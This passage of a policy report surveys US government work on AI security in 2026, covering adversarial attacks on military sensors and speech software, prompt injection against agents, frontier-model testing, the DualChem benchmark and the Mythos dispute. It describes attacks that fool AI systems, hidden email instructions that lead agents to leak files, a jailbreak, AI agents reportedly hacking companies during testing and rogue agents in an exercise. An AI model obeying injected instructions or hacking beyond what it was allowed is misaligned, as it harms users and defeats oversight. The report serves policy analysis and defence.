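The team acknowledges that this calculation treats each frame as a separate trial. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a patch that fools one will probably fool the next. If a patch that fooled one frame always fooled the rest, the chance of staying hidden would remain 99 per cent. The true figure is somewhere between the two, and the problem of size is a better argument against patches.

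The team simulated small metal reflectors on vehicles in radar pictures. A detection program's score for finding and identifying the vehicles fell from 57 to 32 out of 100, but returned to 56 after the team retrained the program on pictures with reflectors. Reflectors also appear as bright spots, which attract attention. Enemies with suitable transmitters could put false information into a radar picture, but that would fool people as well as AI, so they would gain nothing by tailoring it to AI.

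*Speech.* The team compared a sophisticated attack with crude ones on software that identifies speakers, using recordings of 100 people speaking Mandarin.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82 per cent |
| Lower volume | 75 per cent |
| Sophisticated attack | 70 per cent |
| Added static | 56 per cent |
| Slightly lower sampling rate | 32 per cent |

The crude methods worked better, but the comparison was uneven because other researchers had designed the sophisticated attack to fool software that turns speech into text. It did that very well. The team used it to make the software transcribe a recording of "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward", with no difference that a listener could hear. The attack failed when they sent the recording by radio. Zhang and colleagues also cite a newer method that fooled speaker identification 70 to 100 per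 cent of the time when played aloud, though only in quiet laboratories. They thought attacks on speech might soon matter in practice.

They conclude that attacks designed to hide objects from AI are less of a risk to the Defense Department than academic research implies, and that older forms of concealment are often cheaper, more practical and more effective. The evidence is good for cameras at long range but weaker for speech. Even if the conclusion is right, the software remains vulnerable, because an enemy may be able to defeat it more easily with a little static than with advanced mathematics.

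The main proposed remedy is to combine several types of sensor, since a painted pattern does not affect radar, but not to rely on a simple vote among them. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car had three types of sensor, but its software reclassified her at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded its record of her movements each time. A better system would keep tracking an object even when its classification changed.

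The team also wants specialists who watch for signs of an attack and respond quickly. Engineers can usually retrain a model against a trick once they know about it, so each trick may work only briefly. But an attack that hides something is hard to notice because it produces no alarm.

### Ordinary hacking as an easier route

Smith and Ingram of Sandia, one of the three nuclear weapons laboratories, reviewed the attacks that RAND left out. They found that ordinary cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model. An intruder could alter a camera's picture on its way to the AI, change the model's numbers or slow the computer until its answers arrive too late, rather than paint a vehicle to fool the camera.

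AI developers rarely build everything themselves, and the models, data and software they download from public websites give attackers many ways into their systems. In late 2022 attackers uploaded a malicious program under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular set of AI tools, and some computers installed the false version automatically. In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and others were still turning up a year later. Developers can check digital signatures and test downloads on an isolated computer, but Smith and Ingram complain that the AI community cares more about performance than security.

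These cases show that such attacks happen, but a survey of cases cannot show how often they succeed against military systems, which are usually harder to reach. The finding also applies only if the attacker already has access to the system. RAND's team assumed the attacker did not, so the two studies are compatible. An enemy inside the network has better options than one outside it, who has to deceive the sensors from a distance, which is hard.

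Zhang and colleagues note that an intruder could also do something more destructive than fool an AI system. But destruction would reveal the intruder, whereas the owners of a detector that misses one type of vehicle might not notice for months. The first precaution in either case is strong cyber defence, which the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the Air Force, calls the first line of defence against many, and probably most, attacks on AI.

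### Language models and agents

RAND's reassuring finding does not apply well to the language models and agents of 2026. The patches failed because distance blurred them, whereas an instruction hidden in an email reaches the model exactly as the attacker wrote it. The attacker needs no mathematics, and can practise on commercial or downloadable models that may closely resemble the target. Hidden instructions therefore resemble the cheap, ordinary tricks that did best in RAND's tests more than the sophisticated attacks that did worst.

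An agent's mistake can also do more harm than a detector's failure to spot a vehicle, because an agent that follows a malicious instruction may send out files or run harmful code. Smith and Ingram cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could have leaked data through the documents it consulted. They recommend limiting automation in all such systems. That advice is becoming harder to follow now that agents can do long tasks alone, because much of their value comes from not needing a person to approve each step.

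RAND's method is still useful. The first step is to ask whether the enemy can deliver the attack, what it would cost and whether something easier would work as well. An agent that reads only maintenance records on a closed network is fairly safe from outsiders, but one that sorts foreign news, captured documents or intercepted messages is more exposed because it reads what the enemy writes. RAND's remedy for attacks on cameras was to combine sources, which may help less with text because an enemy can plant the same sentence in several documents. No public study appears to have put military agents through anything like the desert test.

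### The NSA's security centre

General Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA, announced the agency's AI Security Center in September 2023. According to Breaking Defense, the NSA had just completed a study finding that adversaries were moving quickly to exploit weaknesses in American and allied AI. The NSA now calls the centre the Super Intelligence Security Center, using the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Its work seems unchanged, since its page defines "SI security" in almost the same words Nakasone used for AI security in 2023.

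The centre helps protect AI in national security systems, such as weapons, spacecraft and classified networks, and in the companies that supply the armed forces. According to The Next Wave, the centre sorts threats into six categories. Four are attacks on American AI and two are an adversary's use of AI, for hacking and for forged media, so its staff do counter-AI work in both senses.

Its partners are AI companies, universities, national laboratories, federally funded research centres, other agencies and allied governments. Companies know how their models work and see suspicious activity on their own computers. The NSA knows from secret intelligence who is planning an attack. The exchange makes sense, but outsiders can judge it only by what the NSA publishes, which is mostly general advice. The agency has issued guidance with American and foreign partners on four main subjects:

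- developing AI systems securely (November 2023)
- deploying them securely (2024), the first guidance that the centre led, according to OODA Loop's *NSA Artificial Intelligence Security Center and Global IC Partners*
- protecting the data that AI systems learn from and use (May 2025)
- adding AI to the equipment that runs physical processes, such as power stations (December 2025)

The emphasis on data and surrounding systems fits Smith and Ingram's findings. None of the four is mainly about agents.

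### What Congress has asked of the centre

Congress gave the centre a legal basis in December 2024. The law requires it to write guidance on defending against counter-AI techniques and to promote the secure use of AI. Unlike the CWMD Office, the centre also has some protection from closure. According to AGORA's text of the law, the NSA may not close it for three years and must explain its reasons to the intelligence committees six months before closing it.

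A year later, Congress also required the NSA to develop guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")*, 2025). The NSA must identify which parts of the supply chain would help a rival most, and how developers can detect an attack and recover from it. The section sets no deadline and lets the agency issue the guidance in classified form. As of July 2026, the NSA's public list of AI announcements included no such guidance.

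The Senate Intelligence Committee's proposed *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would have the centre run a three-year trial in sharing secret intelligence with AI developers. The centre could warn them about attempts to steal or sabotage their models, or to use them for hacking and weapons design, but it could not set standards for them. Only developers that serve the Defense Department or an intelligence agency could take part. A company that lost its government work, as Anthropic was in danger of doing in 2026, might therefore miss warnings about attacks on a model that millions of people use.

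The bill would also require the centre to give outside researchers a place to test the security of AI systems, including unreleased models. Senators had proposed a test-bed with access to companies' private models in 2024, but the final law left it out. Such access would help address the lack of good ways to evaluate a model's security, which Shipp and colleagues identified in 2020. The House Intelligence Committee has approved its own bill to expand the centre's role. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

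The Senate bill also addresses a conflict within the NSA, which both protects American systems and spies on foreign ones. When the government finds a flaw in software, officials weigh whether to tell the maker or keep it secret for spying. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the NSA would have to study whether that procedure works for AI. The choice may be harder than with ordinary software, because a trick that fools a Chinese model may also fool American ones. If the NSA keeps the trick secret, American developers cannot train their models to resist it.

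## Government testing of frontier models

In June 2026 President Trump gave the NSA the job of deciding which new AI models are good enough at hacking for the government to examine before release. Until then, the main tester had been a small centre at NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute soon after President Biden's executive order of October 2023. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by late October 2026, when FedScoop ran *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The name fits an order of 29 September in which the President told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".

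The centre cannot stop a company from releasing a model, and it tests new models before release only if their developers agree. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service, these gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, but did not provide for public reporting of the tests or cover every leading developer. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. Helpers Blog's *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026) argues that serious laboratories could no longer easily ignore the centre, though no law required them to use it.

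The centre published some of its findings. In late 2024 it released results for one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model, which it had tested with its British counterpart. In September 2025 it reported on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. Hospitals and banks can use such findings when choosing a model, and would have difficulty producing them on their own.

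Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts the centre's budget at $15 million and calls that too little for reliable, systematic testing. NIST is investing more than that in the two centres that MITRE runs for it.

### The TRAINS taskforce

A standards agency employs few people who can judge an answer about nerve agents or military networks. On 20 November 2024, four weeks after President Biden issued NSM-25, the institute therefore set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce and took the chair. The first members were:

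- the Defense Department, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- DHS, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health

The institute listed the subjects as nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Members were to lend specialists and equipment, and to jointly develop new tests, assess risks and run red-team exercises.

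Under this arrangement, the developer first agrees to let the centre test an unfinished or unreleased model. The centre's staff can run general tests themselves and call on other members for the rest. Energy Department scientists, for example, handle nuclear questions. The evaluators then report their findings to the company, which decides whether to change the model, delay it or release it as planned. Evaluators learn most from a version that does not refuse requests, because a refusal does not show whether the model could have answered.

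The government has said little in public about the taskforce since. Helpers Blog mentioned "interagency national-security workflows" alongside the May 2026 agreements, which is thin evidence that departments were still working on tests together. President Trump's June 2026 order does not mention the taskforce. The order's part on model testing names the NSA, CISA, the Treasury and NIST, but not the Energy Department or the National Institutes of Health, which supplied much of the taskforce's expertise on weapons and disease.

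### From a test score to a judgement of risk

To judge what an attacker could do with a model, evaluators combine several kinds of evidence.

*Question sets.* The cheapest test is to put several hundred questions to a model and count the correct answers. Evaluators still lack common rules for doing this well. In early 2026, when the centre asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* said consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

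One difficulty is a distinction that NIST draws, according to ExecutiveGov, between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on similar questions in general. Suppose that a model answers 402 of 600 questions correctly. Its accuracy on that set is 67 per cent. If the 600 were a random sample of all such questions, the margin of error for the wider group would be:

1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 600) ≈ 3.8 percentage points

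The model's general accuracy would then probably be between 63 and 71 per cent, so another model that scored 65 per cent might be just as good. The real uncertainty is larger because experts do not choose the questions at random.

Question sets also become less informative as models improve. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined biology tests for RAND using item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together. A question that every model answers correctly cannot distinguish a better model from a worse one, and they found that many of the tasks had stopped being informative for this sort of reason. A smaller group of hard tasks still separated the models, and recent gains were concentrated in those tasks, which researchers expect to matter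 most for real dangers. A model's overall score can therefore change little while the ability that worries evaluators rises quickly.

*Tasks done by agents.* An evaluator can give an agent a goal, such as breaking into a simulated network, and see how far it gets. Suppose it succeeds in 3 of 20 attempts, or 15 per cent. That sounds reassuring, but an attacker who can try ten times without being caught has a much better chance of succeeding at least once:

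1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80 per cent

If each failure sets off an alarm, the attacker may get only one try, in which case the 15 per cent figure is the relevant one. That figure is imprecise, because three successes in twenty attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 3 to 38 per cent.

Hacking suits this kind of test because the whole task takes place on computers. Even so, CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* says that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises, and that after recent containment failures, evaluators should not attempt this. It recommends that they publish these limits with their scores.

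The most direct way to measure uplift is to compare people who have the model with people who do not. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which included tasks that took up to 13 hours, found that novices with access to language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without (margin of error 2.63 to 6.87). On three of four question sets, novices with the models also beat experts who had only the internet. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

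"In silico" means on a computer, so nobody in the study had to make anything. The result is therefore substantial evidence about planning and analysis, but almost none about the laboratory work that Callahan, the former head of the CWMD Office, considered the main barrier.

In expert review, specialists read a model's answers and judge whether they are correct, whether they would help in practice and whether the same information is easy to find elsewhere. They can notice when one wrong step out of ten would make an answer fail. But specialists are scarce and sometimes disagree. In the nuclear field, they may also not be free to explain their judgement, as Anthropic found when it built its classifier.

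Tests can help evaluators estimate vulnerability, but they provide little information about the consequences or about the threat, which evaluators need intelligence and police work to assess.

### DualChem as a worked example

Scale AI, which builds tests of AI for governments and businesses, published a chemistry test called DualChem on 28 October 2026. It was the first test produced under a research agreement that Scale and the centre announced in February 2025. According to FedScoop, the government chose the subject after Scale asked which area of national security to begin with. The centre and other federal specialists then advised on the test's scope and question categories.

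DualChem consists of 600 questions on topics such as molecular design, synthesis, purification and the handling of information. Chemists, most of them with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that the same knowledge can serve a legitimate purpose or a harmful one. Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, explains that older safety tests often used openly harmful requests, whereas these questions could come from a graduate student with a failed experiment. This makes them more realistic, since a sensible attacker would not reveal a harmful purpose.

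Scale ran more than 30 models through the test and also gave dual-use tasks to people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry.

| Who answered | Answers correct |
|---|---|
| Chemistry graduates without a model | About 32 per cent |
| Chemistry graduates with a model | About 48 per cent |
| Models alone, on average | About 50 per cent |
| Best models alone | About 67 per cent |

The uplift is 16 percentage points, so the graduates with a model got about 50% more answers than those without. This is much less than the fourfold gain in the biology study, but the chemists started with relevant training and the tasks were different. Sehwag told FedScoop that the aim was to measure uplift for a novice. Someone with a chemistry degree is hardly a novice, and a true beginner might gain more or be unable to use the answers at all.

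The figure could also be too low because the graduates may not have made full use of the models. The best models did much better alone than the graduates did with help, and *LLM Novice Uplift* also found that models alone often outscored the people using them. People may have ignored good advice or asked poor questions, and a patient attacker could learn to do better. But if the graduates in the comparison group could not search the internet, part of the 16 points is help that any search engine would have provided.

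The next difficulty is that a harmful project consists of many steps. Suppose that one requires five correct decisions in a row, that the chance of getting each right is the same as in Scale's test, and that a single error ruins it. (Real projects are not this simple.)

Without a model: 0.32⁵ ≈ 0.3 per cent

With a model: 0.48⁵ ≈ 2.5 per cent

Raising the chance of success at each step by half has multiplied the overall chance by more than seven, but the project still fails about 39 times in 40. If it also needs laboratory work that succeeds once in a hundred tries, with or without AI, the chance with a model drops to about 1 in 4,000. Someone who can detect and correct mistakes would have a far better chance than any of these. An official could therefore accurately cite the same test as evidence of a sevenfold increase in danger or of a danger that remains remote.

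Scale also found that models often recognised the risk in a question but answered anyway in most cases. Sehwag told FedScoop this surprised her most. She had expected models to refuse more often when a question offered little benefit and much risk, but found no such pattern. The models' ratings of how serious a scenario was also agreed only weakly with the experts'.

Answering these questions is not necessarily a fault, since honest chemists ask them. A model that refused them all would appear safe but would be useless to a student. The weak agreement with the experts is more worrying, because a model that cannot distinguish dangerous questions from harmless ones will refuse the wrong ones. Sehwag concludes that refusals alone may be insufficient, which supports using other safeguards, such as checks on who is asking.

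Scale keeps the test data private. Max Fenkell, its head of government relations, told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests and then do well on them without being more capable. Keeping the questions private helps prevent this, but testing a commercial model means sending the questions to its developer's computers, so they stay private only if the developer agrees not to keep them.

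In 2024, the CWMD Office asked for test questions with thresholds for unacceptable answers. DualChem provides questions and scores, but Scale did not propose a score at which a model would be too dangerous to release. Fenkell said the government has to make the policy decisions. He also said Scale could easily build such tests "over and over again" in other fields, which would be useful to the government and good business for Scale.

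The government's own guidance on uplift is still a draft. The centre asked for comments on it on 24 November 2026 and will accept them until 22 February (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). When the centre made that request, officials had already finished a framework for testing models, but it covered hacking and not chemistry.

### Executive Order 14409 and the events of June

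President Trump signed the order that led to that framework on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary process, which works roughly like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, by comparing the model's hacking ability with a threshold. The tests are classified.
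3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The length of the government's access was a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The signed version also gave a consulting role to the commerce secretary and, through the secretary, to NIST.

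The order has no rule for what happens if testing shows that a model is alarmingly capable. It also states that its section on testing does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit. The Congressional Research Service notes that gaps could remain if a big developer declines to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow or 30 days is too short to find the dangers.

A week later, on 9 June, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the order took effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models and how much the public would see.

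The centre had defenders in Congress. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), which cites the Journal's article, praises the centre as a trusted resource for American developers and credits it with showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones. The public comparisons are a good reason to support the centre, even for an administration that cares mainly about competition with China, since few customers will avoid a Chinese model because of a secret report on its flaws.

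Also in June, the administration forced Anthropic to disable a powerful new model, citing security concerns. Sy and Hudgins called the move unprecedented in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Officials had become more worried about hacking since Anthropic warned earlier in the year that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws. While the government carried out a cybersecurity review later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted new models to customers it had approved, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*.

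Every developer later invited to a voluntary test knew that the government had promised not to require permission and then, within weeks, had shown that it could take a model off the market.

### The unpublished framework

Over the summer Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic before it, faced reports that its AI had hacked another company during testing. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework for voluntary tests of AI models' hacking abilities was complete. An official said that it had met its deadline and that talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

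Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the framework, the measures used in the tests or the starting date. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials would not say who had seen the framework. Two days after the announcement, Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that lawmakers were attacking the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

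The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed questions outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covered and whether companies that joined could still share models with foreign governments. The last point affects Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests American models.

NIST, meanwhile, continued to build public tools. In July it opened a separate platform, the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses data unavailable elsewhere to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). DualChem followed in October. It is unclear whether the centre's pause on reports about particular models has ended, but the public can now compare models in chemistry, at least, because a company published the scores.

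### The September accord and the December deadlines

On 29 September President Trump and the industry signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Robles reported that the White House unveiled it together with the order on the name "super intelligence". The accord added promises about how companies run themselves, which the June order did not cover.

Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

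Auditors could check whether a company does what it says between releases, which tests don't show. But they are supposed to be in place before the standards exist, so at first they may have little to audit against. The companies also choose the auditors and presumably pay them. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but the law lets regulators punish those auditors for bad work, and a voluntary accord has no such penalty.

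### Reasons for secrecy and the case against it

The administration has not fully explained in public why it keeps the framework secret, but some of the reasons are easy to understand. A test of hacking ability may draw on the NSA's own methods of attack, and criminals would learn from a published result which model to use. Developers who had seen the questions could also train a model to pass them. Companies would be reluctant to hand over unreleased models without a promise of confidentiality, and the order allows for protection of their intellectual property. The Congressional Research Service warns, however, that sensitive details of many companies' models, gathered in federal systems, could themselves become a target.

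These reasons justify hiding the questions and some of the answers, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding which models are covered, who decides and what happens next. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts classified tests but proposes a public threshold, based on computing power or ability, so developers would know whether to expect a review. A threshold based on computing power would reveal no secrets, though it would have the same defects as Gladstone's.

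In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Jake Taylor, who established CAISI and now runs an AI company, goes further and calls for standard tests that are public and open to interpretation. His reason is that AI systems' abilities are growing faster than the ability to check them. Evaluators could publish their methods and scores but keep the questions private, which is close to what Scale did. Fully public questions would soon lose their value for the reason Fenkell gave.

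The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the most detailed proposals. It objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It also points out that the order has no criteria for trusted partners, even though they get early access to the most powerful models.

For the first problem, the federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors. It suggests four, run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. These centres already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience with AI and cybersecurity, and they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision,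 as they do when they approve cloud services. For the second problem, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on the work those partners do.

Public criteria would take little effort and would make it harder to reward political friends with early access. The plan for assessors is also good, but it would ensure independence only from AI companies. The Defense Department sponsors the four centres and includes the NSA, so the doubts about HSOAC's independence from DHS apply to these centres too. The federation concedes that the assessors' work would need extra resources. It would also take time, and if it had to fit within the 30 days, the NSA would have less time for its own tests.

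Other critics disagree about whether the framework is too weak or too strong. Third Way considers voluntary testing too weak because a company can withdraw at any time. It wants a mandatory review with the power to keep failing models off the market. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

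After the events of June, both complaints are reasonable. A company that sells to the government, or fears an order like the one Anthropic received, cannot comfortably refuse testing. But the pressure comes from whichever administration is in office, and a company has no published standard to meet and no obvious way to appeal. If officials lost interest, the tests could stop. A statute would address both problems by making the duty permanent and setting limits on the officials who enforce it.

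An article in War on the Rocks draws a similar lesson and calls for a permanent institution and the same process for every developer. In response to the usual objection that industry or politicians would capture such an agency, it argues that companies' unchecked claims already determine what happens to the public. Members of Congress have proposed several bills along these lines. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security tests, according to Tech Policy Press. The AI Incident Reporting Act would have the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders about serious incidents.

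### The request to pause cryptography research

The New York Times reported that in early December 2026 the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. None of these tests or agreements covered such a pause. According to Digg's summary of the report, a small team coordinating with the agency was to do any further work. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

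Executive Order 14409 was little help here. Its tests measure what a model can do before outsiders get access to it, but the companies had already made these discoveries with models under their own control, and delaying a release would not undo them. The order also does not give the NSA power to stop research, so the agency could only ask the companies to stop.

The companies replied on 5 December in a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography. They did not announce a pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. Outsiders would need to see the weaknesses to check whether they pose an immediate threat.

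A pause would give the owners of vulnerable systems time to replace them before anyone published an attack. But because the NSA also spies, it may want to keep a weakness secret for longer than public safety requires. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure and against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

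## The proposed AI threat fusion centre and the dispute over plausibility

The government and AI companies had to work out the rules as they went along in the cryptography dispute of December 2026, as they had earlier that year in a larger dispute over Anthropic's Mythos model. In July, after the Mythos dispute, Rebecca Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, proposed a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center where officials and companies would share secret information about hostile uses of AI. "Fusion" is the intelligence agencies' word for combining reports from different sources.

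Hersman has spent much of her career on weapons of mass destruction. She was the deputy assistant secretary of defense responsible for the subject and later directed the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. She now works at GovAI, which researches AI policy.

Less than three weeks later, the same website, War on the Rocks, published *Possible Is Not Plausible*, in which Arnold and Mauroni (2026) argued that nightmare scenarios already have too much influence on American policy towards CBRN weapons. April Arnold has worked on arms control and nonproliferation for 15 years, and Al Mauroni has worked on the armed forces' chemical and biological defences for 40. They do not mention Hersman's proposal, but they dispute the kind of fear behind it.

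### The Mythos release decision

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help, and combined several flaws into a single attack. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for a general release and instead started Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners early access so that they could strengthen their defences before attackers had anything similar.

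On 12 June the government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards. The company disputed the decision, saying the trigger was a jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards) that worked only in narrow cases. Anthropic restored access to both models on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government.

Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game", an informal match in which the players make up the rules. She blames complicated law, obstacles to sharing information and the lack of a standard process. She also thinks the government's seemingly arbitrary conduct used up much of the trust between the two sides.

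Her diagnosis is only partly convincing. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had briefed officials, including people at CISA and CAISI, on Mythos, so the government had known for weeks roughly what the model could do. The two sides seem to have lacked an agreed way to judge how serious one jailbreak was, and a rule about what should follow. A permanent centre could help with the technical judgement, but only the president or Congress could set the rule.

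Hersman expects the next crisis to involve biology and to be harder to handle than hacking. Hacking is common and fairly predictable, and companies already have places to report it. Biological attacks are rare, governments keep most of what they know about would-be attackers secret, and AI companies have no established channel for reporting what they notice. She writes that by 2025 models were outperforming 94 per cent of expert virologists on one extensive test. She accepts that the test measures knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon, but takes the result as a sign of how quickly models are improving.

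### What the centre would collect and do

The government would give companies intelligence on how hostile states and groups try to acquire weapons, so that the companies could base their tests and filters on real behaviour. The companies would report suspicious patterns of use, dangerous questions and answers, discoveries about what their models can do, and signs that foreign actors were targeting them. They would not hand over trade secrets or records that identify users.

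The centre's staff would turn this material into risk assessments, run classified tests of models, judge whether it is safe to release particular scientific data, and pass on warnings in a crisis. An invented case shows roughly how a warning might travel:

1. A company's filter flags an account whose questions have moved, over several weeks, from ordinary virology towards work on a dangerous germ. The company removes the user's name and reports the pattern.
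2. Analysts with security clearances compare the report with secret intelligence, and find that a terrorist group has been trying to recruit biologists.
3. They write a "tear-line" version of the warning, which leaves out the secret sources so that people without full clearances can read it.
4. Other companies look for similar conversations and adjust their filters, while government agencies decide whether to investigate.

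The last step is the least developed. Hersman wants firewalls that keep regulators and police from using the shared data for punitive action, since companies would otherwise not share it. She would also keep the centre out of domestic law enforcement and foreign intelligence collection. But someone has to identify a real attacker in order to stop them. The police could presumably go to the company with a warrant, but Hersman does not describe that handover, and people could die if it is delayed.

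She models the centre's structure on the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings several agencies together under rules that protect information about Americans. The AI centre would combine technical specialists from agencies such as the NSA, analysts from the CIA and staff from the companies, and government and the companies would share in governing it. Security clearances are slow and go only to US citizens, so she expects a small core of fully cleared experts and a wider group whom officials would brief once on a particular secret. Companies would share the costs and lend staff, which would help offset the gap between government and industry salaries.

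The law is a serious obstacle. Export controls forbid sharing certain information that could help someone make a weapon. A company that reports an alarming answer from its own model may therefore break the law, so staying silent is legally safer. Competition law also makes rivals wary of pooling information. Hersman wants legal protection for companies like that in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, but concedes that the export rules may need new legislation. The CWMD Office's similar proposal for laboratories seems to have made no progress.

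### Prospects and limits of the centre

Hersman cites related proposals from other organisations. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants a single federal "fusion point" for information on AI risk, and CSET has argued for sharing intelligence with developers of frontier models. She hoped officials would use the 120 days that NSPM-11 gave them to build partnerships with companies, start with biology and rehearse with the companies before a crisis.

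Those 120 days ended on 3 October. Two days later, Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that a different body, a White House task force on AI security, was struggling with expertise and partnerships, two of the things Hersman's centre would need most. CISA, which has long dealt with private companies on computer security, had no visible part in the task force. The United States does not appear to have created a centre like the one Hersman described.

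Britain has a centre closer to the one Hersman proposes. In 2026 its domestic security service, MI5, launched an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which draws on the AI Security Institute and other agencies, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks*. It brings security and technical experts together, as Hersman recommends, but the public description does not include AI companies as members. Leaving them out makes it easier to protect secrets but harder to learn what the companies have observed. Hersman would like her centre to work with British and other allied bodies, though she thinks a fully joint one would take too long to negotiate.

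Like Anthropic's nuclear filter, her centre would also miss what people ask open-weight models, since nobody would report it. Membership would give a few large companies secret knowledge that smaller rivals lack. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raises a similar worry about the whole reaction to Mythos. It warns that controls on models could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies, while diverting money and attention from repairing the weak computer systems that make AI hacking so dangerous.

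### RAND's crisis exercise

RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, published in October 2025, gives some support to preparing a shared analysis in advance. Smith and colleagues ran it four times. The participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. They had to work out what a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents meant for American security, discuss the options and recommend a response.

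Participants who blamed China wanted very different measures from those who blamed terrorists or an AI system acting by itself, and the measures were incompatible. A government that guessed wrong might retaliate against a country that had done nothing, while the real attack continued. The participants therefore wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly. Many also thought that current capabilities would be inadequate, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if the agents were acting alone and had spread as widely as the scenario described.

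They gave priority to rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, as well as to resilient infrastructure and a response plan. Hersman's centre could provide some of that analysis, although she wants it to concentrate on CBRN threats because other bodies already deal with hacking.

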